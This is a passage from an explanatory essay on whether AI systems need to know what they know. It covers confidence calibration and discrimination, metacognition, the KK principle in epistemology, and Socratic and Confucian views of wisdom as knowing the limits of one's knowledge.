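# Self-knowledge and machine wisdom: must an artificial system know what it knows?

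## What does it mean for a machine to know what it knows?

Machine self-knowledge is an artificial system's knowledge of its own knowledge, ignorance and internal states. It differs from first-order knowledge, which is what the system knows about the world, such as the date of a battle. Suppose two systems each get six answers right on the same ten-question history quiz. One presents all ten answers alike, while the other marks only the six correct ones. The second system is more useful to a student, who could use the six marked answers and look up the other four.

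Engineers faced this problem well before today's chatbots. IBM built a computer called Watson to compete on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where a wrong answer costs money and a contestant may stay silent. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) compares two theoretical systems that would each get 40% right if they answered every question. When each answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about, the system with perfect confidence estimation gets 80% of them right, because all its right answers fall in that half, while the system whose confidence is unrelated to correctness still gets 40%.

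Two real models come close to the same contrast. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports their results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. Of the answers each model gave, about 24% were right for o4-mini and 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Declining is weak evidence of self-knowledge by itself, since a model could decline at random. But declining half the questions at random should have roughly halved the number of right answers, and gpt-5-thinking-mini scored only two percentage points below o4-mini, which suggests that its refusals were not random. That inference assumes that the two models hold roughly the same facts, which can't be determined from these percentages.

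### Five senses of the phrase

"Knowing what it knows" can mean at least five things, and a system may know what it knows in some of these senses but not others. The year of the Battle of Lepanto, 1571, can serve as an example.

In the least demanding sense, a system knows a date if it *holds the information*, meaning that an ordinary procedure, such as asking, can retrieve it. A printed encyclopedia also holds dates in this sense. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a taxonomy of cognitive abilities from Google DeepMind, classify this as semantic memory, the ability to keep track of facts.

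Being able to say whether one knows something is a separate ability from knowing it, and psychologists call it metamemory. A library catalogue does something similar for books. It can show that a history of Lepanto is on the shelves without containing any of the book's text.

*Recognising ignorance* takes more than detecting that no answer is stored. A system that has stored 1517 by mistake as the date of Lepanto can correctly report that it has an entry, but it still doesn't know the date. Some questions also have no answer to store, like the date of a battle that never took place. Partial knowledge makes the task harder. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can simply decline, but a model that knows a little has to work out how far to trust what it knows.

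*Having confidence that tracks correctness* is a matter of degree. A model's confidence may be explicit, as when it writes "I'm 70% sure", or implicit in the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports that implicit confidence generally separates right answers from wrong ones better than explicit confidence does. So a system can contain a usable signal of whether its answer is right that never reaches the user.

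*Detecting one's own internal states* means noticing what is happening inside oneself, rather than knowing about an outside subject such as Lepanto. In a test called concept injection, researchers add a pattern that stands for some concept to a model's internal activity and then ask whether the model notices anything. A model can give good confidence scores without this ability. It might have learned that questions about obscure skirmishes tend to go wrong, and lower its confidence based on the question alone, as any outside observer could. There is dispute over how much more than detection the word "introspection" requires.

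Researchers often use one name for several of these abilities. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on large language models, found no clear definition of metacognition for such models, and it reviews awareness of knowledge limits separately from introspection on internal states. The separation matters because a good result on one is weak evidence for the other. Burnell and colleagues remark that a system's knowledge about itself could also count as a special case of world knowledge. A model whose training text included articles on the arithmetic mistakes of language models may have learned a true fact about itself in the same way it learned 1571.

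"Know thyself", the maxim from the temple of Apollo at Delphi, can also mean having insight into one's character, motives and values. Researchers test for a machine counterpart by training a model into some habit and checking whether it can describe the habit without having seen a description of it. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats self-awareness as related to metacognition but distinct from it, and includes identity and autobiographical memory in self-awareness as well as the limits of one's knowledge. A system might have excellent confidence scores but no representation of its tendency to flatter users, while a person with real insight into their own vanity may be hopeless at guessing which capitals they can name. Here, "self-knowledge" without a further label has the narrower meaning of knowledge of one's own knowledge, ignorance and internal states.

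### Monitoring and control

Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking and using the result to control what one does next. This account goes back to the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990), who divided cognition into an object level, which does tasks such as recalling a date, and a meta level. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* entry, the meta level contains a dynamic model of the object level. Monitoring passes information from the object level to the meta level, and control passes commands back. When a student senses that she hasn't absorbed a page and reads it again, the sensing is monitoring and the decision to reread is control.

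Watson completed a cycle of monitoring and control in about three seconds per question. For monitoring, each component assigned a confidence score to its own output, and a machine-learning method combined these scores into one for the final answer. For control, the program used the combined score to decide whether to press the buzzer.

Monitoring and control can exist separately. Li and colleagues describe a self-driving car with a subsystem that monitors the operating parameters and reports errors but cannot change what the car does. A chatbot with a fixed rule to refuse every question about drug doses would have control without monitoring, so it would refuse even the questions it could have answered correctly. Liu and colleagues report that language models sometimes contain information that predicts whether they will succeed or fail, but that this information often doesn't change what they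 do.

A system's ability to report its uncertainty matters more when a person acts on its answer, while its ability to adjust its own behavior matters more when it acts alone. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) contrasts a system that flags possible abnormalities for a radiologist with one that drives a car unaided. The radiologist needs to know how uncertain the system is about each scan so that she can decide which to check first. The driving system needs to change how it drives when it is uncertain, but it doesn't need to report its uncertainty to anyone.

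AI researchers also use "metacognition" more loosely, often to mean only having a model review and revise its output. The revision may well be better, but it is evidence of monitoring only if something the model registered about the first draft led to the change.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can track correctness in two ways. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a system is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is the degree to which confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, regardless of average confidence.

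An invented example shows how they differ. Systems A and B each answer ten questions and get six right. A gives every answer a confidence of 60%, while B gives 90% to each right answer and 80% to each wrong one.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the six right answers | 60% | 90% |
| Confidence on the four wrong answers | 60% | 80% |
| Average confidence | 60% | 86% |
| Share of answers that are right | 60% | 60% |
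| Right–wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence | 0 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. System B's confidence distinguishes them perfectly but is 26 points too high on average. It gives 90% confidence to all its right answers, which is 10 points too low, and 80% to all its wrong ones, which is 80 points too high.

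Steyvers and Peters describe the usual summary scores. For calibration, researchers average the gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels, commonly weighting each level by its number of answers. System A scores 0 and System B scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 38 points. For discrimination, they calculate the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. System B scores 1 and System A scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.

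A user of System B who discovers that 85% is the right cutoff can keep the six answers above it and discard the four below. A user who takes its 80% at face value will expect about three of those four answers to be right, but all four are wrong. System A's confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help its user choose between answers. According to Servajean and Servajean, poor calibration leads users to misread a confidence score, while zero discrimination makes the score uninformative.

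System B's fault is also easier for an outsider to repair. Anyone with a record of its past answers could relabel its 90% as 100% and its 80% as 0%, and the repair would last for as long as the pattern held on new questions. Relabeling can't separate System A's right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same number.

Real systems usually fall somewhere between A and B. Ferrucci and colleagues tested PIQUANT, a question-answering program IBM had before Watson, on 500 randomly sampled *Jeopardy!* clues. It got 13% right overall, but 47% right on the 5% of clues where its confidence was highest. PIQUANT was bad at the quiz but had some ability to pick out its better answers. Comparing it fairly with a stronger system is harder, because skill at the questions affects how well a system's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. Signal-detection measures, borrowed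 from psychology, try to correct for that.

### Two ways of producing an answer

A *generative model* composes its answer from patterns stored in its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Most generative models are now large language models, which first learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. OpenAI notes that no sentence in that text is labeled true or false. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It continues "The Battle of Lepanto took place in" with "1571" because its weights make that continuation likely.

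The system follows the same steps when the question is about a skirmish that the training text never mentioned, and it can still answer with a year. The basic procedure doesn't check whether the system has any information about the skirmish. The probabilities may well be more spread out in such a case, and a system could monitor that. But these are probabilities of words, and a word can be likely for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is true.

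A *retrieval-based system* finds records or passages in a separate store. In the simplest kind, a catalogue search, software turns the question into a query, compares it with an index, ranks the matches and returns the best ones, or returns nothing. Watson was a far more elaborate system that searched its own stock of text, without live web search, and scored many candidate answers against one another. An empty result is a sign of ignorance that a generative model does not automatically provide. But it applies only to the store, and a search can miss a record because of a variant spelling. A record it finds can also be false.

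Many current products mix the two designs. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software fetches passages from a store and gives them to a generative model, which writes the answer. What the system knows then depends on whether the store counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues point out that a test of memory for historical events stops measuring memory once the system can search the internet. They still favour evaluating the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest.

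### Knowledge, understanding and wisdom

Whether a machine needs self-knowledge depends on what we want to credit it with. Suppose a system reliably gives the date 1571 but cannot tell that answer from its bad ones. Whether it knows the date may depend on the KK principle, which says that whoever knows something also knows, or is in a position to know, that they know it. If the principle is true, the quiz system with no marks beside its answers may know none of the six things it got right, but if the principle is false, it may know all six.

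Understanding raises a different question because it concerns how facts are connected, such as why the Ottoman fleet lost at Lepanto and what would have followed had it won. People who understand a subject can often tell where their explanation of it falls short. That ability may be part of understanding, or it may only tend to accompany it.

Wisdom seems to have the closest link to self-knowledge. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) analyse wisdom as a set of strategies for handling problems that calculation can't solve, plus metacognitive strategies for managing those strategies. The metacognitive strategies include intellectual humility, which is awareness of the limits of one's knowledge and of one's fallibility. One of their examples is a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows more about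 the patient's history. She would know just as much medicine if she had not asked. On their account, a machine could know all of cardiology and still lack wisdom. But the account makes metacognition part of wisdom from the start, and whether it belongs there needs a separate argument.

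## Does knowing something require knowing that one knows it?

The simple version of the KK principle says that if one knows a claim p, one knows that one knows it (Kp → KKp). Recent defenders usually prefer a weaker version, on which someone who knows that p need only be *in a position* to know that they know it. A student who knows the date of the Battle of Lepanto but has never wondered whether she knows it is a counterexample only to the simple version.

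If even the weaker version is true, a machine that cannot have self-knowledge cannot have first-order knowledge either. The principle also applies to its own results, so KKp leads to KKKp, and so on without end.

### Hintikka's argument from conclusive evidence

The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka defended the principle in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which contains one of the first formal logics of knowledge. His reasoning is hard to follow, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs it with the help of a paper he published in 1970. In this reconstruction, evidence is conclusive if nobody who has it could later learn anything that gave them a reason to give up the belief. The argument assumes that knowledge requires conclusive evidence. If a historian's evidence for 1571 leaves open the possibility that she doesn't know the date,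 further inquiry could, in principle, show her that she doesn't know it. That would give her a reason to stop believing it, because people shouldn't believe things they don't know, so her evidence isn't conclusive. Conclusive evidence must therefore rule out the possibility that one doesn't know, and someone who has it can tell that they know.

Hardly any belief meets this standard. A newly discovered letter could give any historian some reason to doubt the date 1571. Hintikka accepted that his argument covers only a very strong concept of knowledge, and by 1970 he was using the KK principle to criticise that concept, because he thought evidence that makes further inquiry pointless is bad for science and philosophy. He could also set aside the objection that animals and young children know things without having any concept of knowledge, since it relies on the everyday sense of "know". Neither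 a machine that learned its dates from fallible text nor the people who wrote that text have conclusive evidence for them.

### Williamson's tree

The best-known argument against the principle comes from Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). A man called Mr Magoo looks at a distant tree and judges its height by eye. The tree is 666 inches tall. Magoo can tell that it is neither tiny nor gigantic, but he can't judge its height to the inch. As Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, point out, the argument is a reductio, which derives a contradiction from this ordinary situation:

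1. Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
2. His eyesight can't separate heights one inch apart. So if the tree is 1 inch taller than some height, he doesn't know that it isn't that height. Magoo has thought about his eyesight and knows this too.
3. By the KK principle, since he knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall, he knows that he knows it.
4. He can now reason: "If the tree were 1 inch tall, I wouldn't know that it isn't 0 inches tall. But I do know that. So it isn't 1 inch tall." If people know what they competently deduce from things they know, Magoo knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall.
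5. The same reasoning takes him from 1 inch to 2, from 2 to 3, and eventually to the conclusion that he knows the tree is not 666 inches tall. But it is 666 inches tall, and nobody can know something false.

At least one assumption must be false, and Williamson rejects the KK principle. He supports step 2 by arguing that knowledge needs a margin for error. If Magoo believes that a 666-inch tree isn't 665 inches tall, his belief is true, but he would have held it just as firmly had the tree been an inch shorter and the belief false.

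An example with invented figures shows how the principle could fail. Suppose Magoo can judge any tree's height to within 100 inches. Looking at the 666-inch tree, he knows it is between 566 and 766 inches tall, so he knows it isn't 500. But for all he knows it is 566 inches tall, and if it were, he would know only that it was between 466 and 666, which leaves 500 open. So he knows the tree isn't 500 inches tall without knowing that he knows. For each further "knows that", the height he rules out must be another 100 inches away from the true height.

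Williamson uses similar reasoning about inner states. Someone feels cold at dawn and warms up so slowly that she never notices a change from one millisecond to the next, yet by noon she feels hot. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she must still feel cold a millisecond later, or her belief would have been too close to error to count as knowledge. If she also knew she felt cold whenever she did, feeling cold at dawn would guarantee feeling cold a millisecond later, and so on until noon, when she actually feels hot. So she must sometimes feel cold without being in a position to know it. If that is right, gaps in a machine's detection of its own states would not by themselves distinguish it from a person.

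Critics have mostly attacked the margin-for-error premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by Neta and Rohrbaugh in which someone drinks pure water beside a lottery winner who would have undetectably poisoned it if she had lost. The drinker seems to know that the water is pure, although he could easily have been wrong. The case is a problem for a general rule that knowledge must be safe from error, but it is less of a problem for the argument about the tree, where Magoo's inability to see one-inch differences directly supports the premise. Srinivasan (2015) also defends the premise in *Are we luminous?*.

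### How defenders of the principle reply

Robert Stalnaker's reply, in *Luminosity and the KK Thesis* (2015), starts by comparing a knower to a measuring instrument. Roughly, an instrument carries the information that p if it is in a state that it would be in, under normal conditions, only if p were true. Suppose that knowing p is being in such a state while conditions are in fact normal. Then the knower knows p in every normal situation in which they are in that state, so the state also carries the information that the knower knows p.

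Applied to Magoo, this account rejects step 2. Suppose that under normal conditions trees that look like this one are between 566 and 766 inches tall. If such a tree is exactly 566 inches tall, Magoo knows that it isn't 565, even though he has no margin for error. Williamson would call that luck. Stalnaker can answer that a 565-inch tree would look this way only if conditions were abnormal. This answer is more convincing for a fuel gauge, whose maker can state the tolerance within which it works, than for human eyesight, which has no obvious boundary between normal and abnormal error.

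In *Could KK Be OK?*, Greco combines a model in which the KK principle holds with contextualism, the view that the standard for counting as "knowing" shifts with the conversation. Suppose a shopper says she knows that the bakery is open. If a friend asks whether she *knows* that she knows, the question may raise the standard, and by the higher standard she may not even know that the bakery is open. On Greco's view, KK holds within each context, and the apparent counterexamples compare knowledge under one standard with knowledge of knowledge under another.

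In *Transparency and the KK Principle*, Das and Salow argue that people often find out what they know by looking at the world rather than at themselves. Someone packing for a holiday wonders whether she knows her friends' addresses well enough to leave her address book at home. She runs through the addresses (X lives at A, Y lives at B) and concludes that she knows them. Das and Salow call the rule she follows KNOW: if p, believe that you know that p. To follow the rule, and not just try to, she must know that p, so the belief it gives her is always true. Following the rule "if the doorbell rings, believe that someone is at the door" can produce a false belief, because faulty wiring can ring a bell. KNOW is more like deducing "p or q" from p. Das and Salow argue that if people are always in a position to know what they can deduce so simply, they should also be in a position to know that they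 know.

This defence has exceptions. Someone may lack the concept of knowledge, or may have knowledge that they can't use in reasoning, like a man who can dial a friend's number without thinking but can't otherwise recall the digits. Thinking about whether one knows can also raise doubts that destroy the original belief. Das and Salow still have to show that beliefs formed by following KNOW are safe, meaning that they could not easily have been false. They argue that this depends on how one specifies the method behind an inferred belief, and they defend a specification on which such beliefs are safe. The exceptions matter for machines because a system may well lack the concept of knowledge, or store facts in a form it can use for only one task. Such a system could know a date without being in a position to know that it knows it.

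### Norman and Truetemp

These arguments about KK assume that some beliefs are knowledge, but don't specify what makes them knowledge. *Internalists* hold that people can tell by introspection and reflection whether their beliefs qualify. *Externalists* hold that whether a belief qualifies may depend on facts that only outside investigation would reveal. On the best-known externalist theory, reliabilism, knowledge is roughly true belief that comes from a reliable process. The believer needn't know that the process is reliable or even that it exists. Externalists therefore tend to reject KK, though Stalnaker, and also Das and Salow, try to show that they don't have to.

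Reliabilism makes it easy for a machine to know things, provided that it has beliefs at all. A thought experiment by Laurence BonJour (1980) suggests that it makes knowledge too easy. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects, but he has no evidence about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief is true and comes from his clairvoyance. BonJour thinks Norman is irrational to hold it, since from Norman's point of view it is a hunch that happens to be right.

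Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp, from *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), is closer to a machine. A surgeon has secretly implanted a tiny thermometer in Truetemp's head, connected to a device that causes him to have accurate thoughts about the temperature. Truetemp thinks, correctly, that it is 104 degrees. He has no idea why such thoughts come to him and has never checked one. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp has correct information but doesn't know that it is 104 degrees, because he has no idea whether the thought is correct.

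A committed reliabilist can reject this verdict. Another response is that Norman and Truetemp lack knowledge because beliefs with no apparent source are usually worthless, and they ignore this when, as adults, they ought to notice it. This explains why their cases seem so much worse than that of an ordinary thermometer. BonJour complains that Norman believes irresponsibly, and this complaint makes sense only for someone who could have asked where the belief came from. A thermometer can't ask, so it can't be irresponsible, but a system that can consider questions about its own sources is closer to Norman's position.

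### Sosa's two kinds of knowledge

Ernest Sosa tried to accommodate both sides by distinguishing animal knowledge from reflective knowledge, most fully in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007). He compares a belief to an archer's shot. Even a skilful shot can hit the target by luck, if one gust blows it off course and another blows it back. Sosa calls a shot *apt* when it hits because of the archer's skill. Animal knowledge is apt belief, meaning belief that is true because of the believer's competence. Reflective knowledge also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt.

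Truetemp may have animal knowledge of the temperature, if the implant's accuracy counts as his own competence, but he lacks reflective knowledge of it. The KK principle fails for animal knowledge, since a creature can believe aptly without beliefs about its beliefs. Reflective knowledge amounts to animal knowledge that one has animal knowledge, so it requires only one extra level, not an endless series.

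Hilary Kornblith has objected that the extra level only adds another process of the same kind. If a reliable process whose workings are hidden from Truetemp isn't good enough at the first level, it is unclear why a second such process, indicating that the first is reliable, should be any better. The objection counts against the idea that reflection brings a wholly different kind of security, but a second process may still have the practical advantage of catching some of the first one's mistakes.

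### Ascribing knowledge from outside

Computer scientists can attribute knowledge to machines in a way that avoids these disputes. Network engineers often say things like "once the sender receives the acknowledgement, it knows that the packet has been delivered". Halpern and Moses gave such statements a precise meaning in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), and *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, develops the approach at length. Each processor has a *local state*, which holds the information available to it. A *global state* describes the whole system at a moment, including every local state. A processor knows p if p is true in every possible global state in which its local state is the same as it is now.

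Suppose a sender transmits a packet of data to a receiver over an unreliable link. The receiver returns an acknowledgement, which may also get lost. Let p be "the packet has arrived". Once each message sent has arrived or been lost, there are three possible global states.

| Global state | Sender's local state | Receiver's local state | Is p true? | Does the sender know p? | Does the receiver know p? |
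|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: packet lost | waiting | empty | no | no | no |
| B: packet arrived, acknowledgement lost | waiting | has packet | yes | no | yes |
| C: both arrived | acknowledged | has packet | yes | yes | yes |

In state B the packet has arrived, but the sender doesn't know it, because its local state is the same as in A. The receiver knows p in both B and C, though it can't tell which of the two is actual.

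By this definition, if the receiver knows p, it also knows that it knows p. Whether it knows p depends only on its local state, so if it knows p in B, it also knows p in C, where its local state is the same. "The receiver knows p" is therefore true in every global state compatible with its local state, which is what it means for the receiver to know that it knows p. Logicians call this *positive introspection*, another name for the KK principle. *Negative introspection* follows in the same way. The sender doesn't know p in A or in B, so whenever it is waiting, it knows that it doesn't know p.

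The problem with Magoo's tree can't arise for the processor, because if A has the same local state as B, and B has the same local state as C, then A has the same local state as C. Looking the same height doesn't work this way, because a 666-inch tree looks as tall as a 665-inch one, which looks as tall as a 664-inch one, and so on, but the 666-inch tree doesn't look as short as a sapling.

Negative introspection is much less plausible for people. A student who has memorised 1517 as the date of Lepanto doesn't know the date, and doesn't know that she doesn't. The processor seems to satisfy the principle only because an outsider has drawn up the list of possible states. Suppose an engineer discovers that a fault can produce a false acknowledgement when no packet has arrived. She must add a fourth state, in which the sender is "acknowledged" and the receiver is empty. The sender now no longer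 knows p even in state C, although its circuits and history haven't changed. By the definition it also "knows" that it doesn't know, yet it still deletes its copy of the packet as it did before.

Halpern and Moses say explicitly that this way of ascribing knowledge requires no awareness and no computation. A processor that stores the product of two large primes "knows" both primes, since they are the factors in every global state where it stores that number, but finding them might take it longer than the age of the universe. A system can also know something in this sense without being able to report it. The sender's program may contain an instruction to delete the packet after an acknowledgement but none for answering the question "do you know whether it arrived?" Halpern and Moses mention a stricter alternative, on which a processor knows only what appears explicitly in a designated part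 of its storage. On that definition, a processor can know a fact without knowing that it knows it, because it can store the fact without recording that it has done so. Engineers can, however, build knowledge bases that answer questions about their own contents.

Knowledge of *another* processor's knowledge is never automatic in this way. In state C the receiver doesn't know that the sender knows p, because the acknowledgement might have been lost. The sender could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then it wouldn't know whether that message had arrived. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge about the other's knowledge.

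### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, also ascribed mental states to machines from outside, but he ascribed less self-knowledge to them. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued, partly to provoke, that a simple thermostat has three possible beliefs: "the room is too cold", "the room is too hot" and "the room is OK". Its goal is that the room should be OK. He thought the ascription was legitimate because it fits how the beliefs arise from observation and lead to action, but he admitted that nobody needs it to understand a thermostat.

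McCarthy wanted to ascribe to a machine no more beliefs than its behaviour and changes of state call for. He ascribes to a thermostat no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo. He also doesn't ascribe to it a belief that it believes the room is too hot, because that would explain nothing the thermostat does. Under Halpern and Moses's definition, which suits proofs about networks, the same thermostat would know that it knows the temperature, if it knows the temperature at all.

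A fault in McCarthy's own heating system illustrates when a machine's beliefs about itself would start to help explain its behavior. One day it was too hot upstairs because a stuck valve had kept the controller from shutting off the hot water. McCarthy saw no reason to say that the system knew it had failed. A better system would detect that its action hadn't worked, report the failure and adapt. He expected beliefs about beliefs to become necessary in programs that work out what information they lack and where to get it. He also thought that introspection should in principle be easier for programs than for people, since a program's whole memory can be inspected, although programmers in 1979 didn't yet know how to make a program examine itself usefully.

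### What follows for a machine with the right answers

The quiz system described earlier gets six of ten history questions right and presents all ten answers in the same way. By Hintikka's strict standard, neither the system nor any historian knows any of the six correct answers. BonJour and Lehrer would also deny the system knowledge, because it has no reason to think that any particular answer is right. Marks beside the six correct answers might not satisfy them, since the marks could come from a second device that is as mysterious to the system as Truetemp's implant is to him. Recent defenders of KK require only that a knower be in a position to know that it knows, and Das and Salow's exceptions would allow for a machine that has no concept of knowledge. Sosa could credit the system with animal knowledge but deny it reflective knowledge. Halpern and Moses's definition can't settle the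 question, because it already assumes introspection.

Everyday knowledge doesn't seem to require self-knowledge. Hintikka's argument doesn't apply to it, and the later defences support a principle too weak to require a knower to actually monitor itself. But rejecting KK doesn't mean that the quiz system knows its six correct answers. Reliabilism requires knowledge to come from a reliable process, and if a single process produced all ten answers, it was right only 60% of the time. A system that withholds the four answers it is unsure of uses a different process that includes the check, and every answer it gives is right. If that record holds up on new questions, a reliabilist could say that the second system knows the date of Lepanto and the first doesn't, even though both give 1571.

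## Does wisdom require knowing the limits of one's knowledge?

Philosophers from several traditions have held that a wise person knows where their knowledge ends, and a few have come close to saying that this is all wisdom is. Wisdom seems to differ in this respect from knowledge of facts, since a person may know that the Battle of Lepanto took place in 1571 without knowing that they know it.

### Socrates and Confucius

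Plato's *Apology* is a version of the speech Socrates made at his trial in 399 BC. Socrates tells the jury that his friend Chaerephon once asked the oracle at Delphi whether anyone was wiser than Socrates, and the priestess answered that nobody was. Socrates didn't think he was wise, but he also didn't think a god could lie, so he tested the answer by looking for someone wiser. He questioned a politician with a reputation for wisdom and decided that neither of them knew anything fine or good, but that the politician thought he did. Socrates concluded that he was wiser in one small respect, because he did not think he knew what he didn't know.

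The poets Socrates questioned had written fine things but explained them worse than almost any bystander could have. He decided that they wrote from inspiration, like prophets, without knowing what they were saying. The craftsmen did know things that he didn't, but they mistakenly thought that skill at a trade also made them wise about the most important matters. Socrates decided that he would rather have neither their knowledge nor their folly than have both. He didn't consider having the knowledge without the folly, which would surely be better. His choice makes sense if the craftsmen's opinions about how to live or how to run a city did more harm than their skill did good, but it makes less sense for a craftsman who gives opinions only about his trade.

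Not thinking that one knows is a very weak condition. A printed encyclopedia meets it, since it doesn't think anything. But Socrates claims more for himself. He says he was conscious of knowing practically nothing, and he takes the oracle to mean that the wisest person recognises how little his wisdom is worth. This recognition also affects what he does. Later in the speech, Plato has him say that to fear death is to think one knows something one doesn't, because nobody knows whether death is the greatest of blessings. Since he knows that he doesn't know this, he won't disobey the oracle out of fear of death.

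In *The Analects*, a collection of sayings attributed to him, Confucius tells a student that knowledge is knowing when you know something and knowing when you don't. The Chinese word for knowledge here, *zhi*, can also mean wisdom. In James Legge's translation (Standard Ebooks), the student should *hold* that he knows a thing when he knows it and *allow* that he doesn't when he doesn't. Legge's wording concerns what a person will admit, and someone may be aware of his ignorance without admitting it.

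Confucius, unlike Socrates, also requires a person to recognize what he does know. A man who answered every question with "I don't know" would never make the politician's mistake, but he would fail Confucius's test whenever he did know the answer. In the next saying, Confucius advises another student, who wants a salaried post, to listen a great deal, put aside what seems doubtful and speak carefully about the rest, so that he will make few mistakes. This abstention is selective, since a student who put everything aside would have nothing to say.

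### The argument of the *Charmides*

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates argues against a view that sounds much like his own. The conversation is about *sophrosyne*, a Greek virtue that includes both self-control and good sense. Benjamin Jowett translates it as "temperance" in some places and "wisdom" in others.

In Plato's *Charmides*, Critias defines wisdom (*sophrosyne*) as doing good. Socrates points out that a doctor sometimes helps a patient without knowing whether the treatment will help, so by this definition the doctor could be wise without knowing it. Critias would rather withdraw the definition than accept that, and he redefines wisdom as self-knowledge, citing the inscription "Know thyself" at Delphi. When Socrates presses him, he specifies that wisdom is knowledge of itself, of every other kind of knowledge and of the absence of knowledge. On this definition, only the wise person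 can tell what he and other people know and don't know. Critias finds it unacceptable that a wise person could be ignorant of himself, but he gives no argument that wisdom requires self-knowledge.

Socrates doubts whether any knowledge can be knowledge of itself. Sight sees colours, and no kind of sight sees only itself and other sights. Similarly, no hearing hears only hearing, and no fear fears only fears. With sizes the idea leads to a contradiction, because anything greater than itself would also be smaller than itself. Socrates leaves open whether self-directed knowledge is possible, saying that it would take a great man to settle the matter.

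The comparison with sizes is weak. W. R. M. Lamb explains in a note to the translation on Perseids that Greek uses the same grammatical form for "greater *than* something" and "knowledge *of* something", and that Socrates treats the two as if they were alike. The comparison with sight is better, but it counts only against a knowledge that has no subject matter besides knowledge itself. It doesn't apply to a student who checks whether she remembers the date of a battle, because the memory she is checking is about the battle. Nelson and Narens divide thinking in the same way, into an object level and a meta level.

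Socrates then grants that a knowledge of knowledge exists and asks what its owner could learn from it. People know about health through medicine and about harmony through music. If wisdom is a separate knowledge whose only subject is knowledge, a wise person can tell *that* he knows something but not *what* he knows. He also can't expose a quack, because he would have to judge whether the man's words and actions are right in matters of health and disease, and only another doctor can do that.

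This is a strong objection to a general faculty of self-knowledge that has no knowledge of any particular subject. It is weaker against someone who has both medical knowledge and a way of monitoring it. If a doctor remembers a dose at once and then calculates the same figure from the patient's weight, her medical knowledge gives her evidence that she knows the dose. Laypeople can also judge doctors to some extent without learning medicine. Johnson and colleagues, who have studied wisdom in people with machines in mind, note that even young children judge what people tell them by whether those people were right before and whether they have a conflict of interest. A patient can likewise ask how many of a surgeon's earlier patients recovered. He will learn something about how well the surgeon does their usual work, but very little about how well they would treat a rare condition they have never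 treated before.

Socrates suggests that knowledge of knowledge may have a more modest use. Someone who has it may learn other subjects more easily and be better at testing other people on the subjects he has learned.

For his last objection, Socrates supposes that Critias was right about everything else. He imagines a city in which everybody does only what they know how to do. No one can pass himself off as a pilot, a doctor or a general. Travellers are safe at sea, cobblers make good shoes, and even the prophets are genuine. Socrates still isn't sure that the citizens would be happy, and asks Critias which kind of knowledge would make them so. They rule out knowledge of draughts and arithmetic. Critias thinks knowledge of health comes nearer, then says that knowledge of good and evil matters most. Socrates replies that in that case wisdom, as Critias defines it, is no use. Without knowledge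 of the good, doctors would still cure people and generals would still protect them, but none of this would really benefit anyone.

Critias answers that wisdom governs all the other kinds of knowledge, including knowledge of the good, and benefits people that way. Socrates replies that knowledge of the good produces the benefit, not wisdom, just as medicine produces health. He dismisses Critias's answer too quickly. A hospital manager who sends each patient to the right specialist doesn't cure anybody, but the patients are better off because of her. Still, she has to know what the hospital is for, because a manager who only wanted to maximise the number of operations could match patients to surgeons just as accurately.

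If this is right, knowing what one knows isn't enough for wisdom. But wisdom might still require it, because the city might need both kinds of knowledge. The conversation ends without a definition.

### Modern theories of wisdom

Recent philosophers have proposed more exact definitions. Sharon Ryan reviews many of them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom* entry, and the encyclopedia's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) brings the debate up to date. Most of the definitions have a simple counterexample.

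| Theory | A wise person is someone who… | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | believes that they are not wise | A fool who correctly believes that he isn't wise |
| Epistemic accuracy | believes they know something exactly when they do know it | A cautious person who knows a few trivial things and claims to know nothing else |
| Factual knowledge | knows a great deal about science, history, literature and so on | A scholar who has no idea how to deal with people or run her own life |
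| Knowing how to live | knows how to live well | Someone who knows how to live well but behaves recklessly |
| Knowing how to live, and doing it | knows how to live well and succeeds | A good adviser who is too depressed to follow his own advice |

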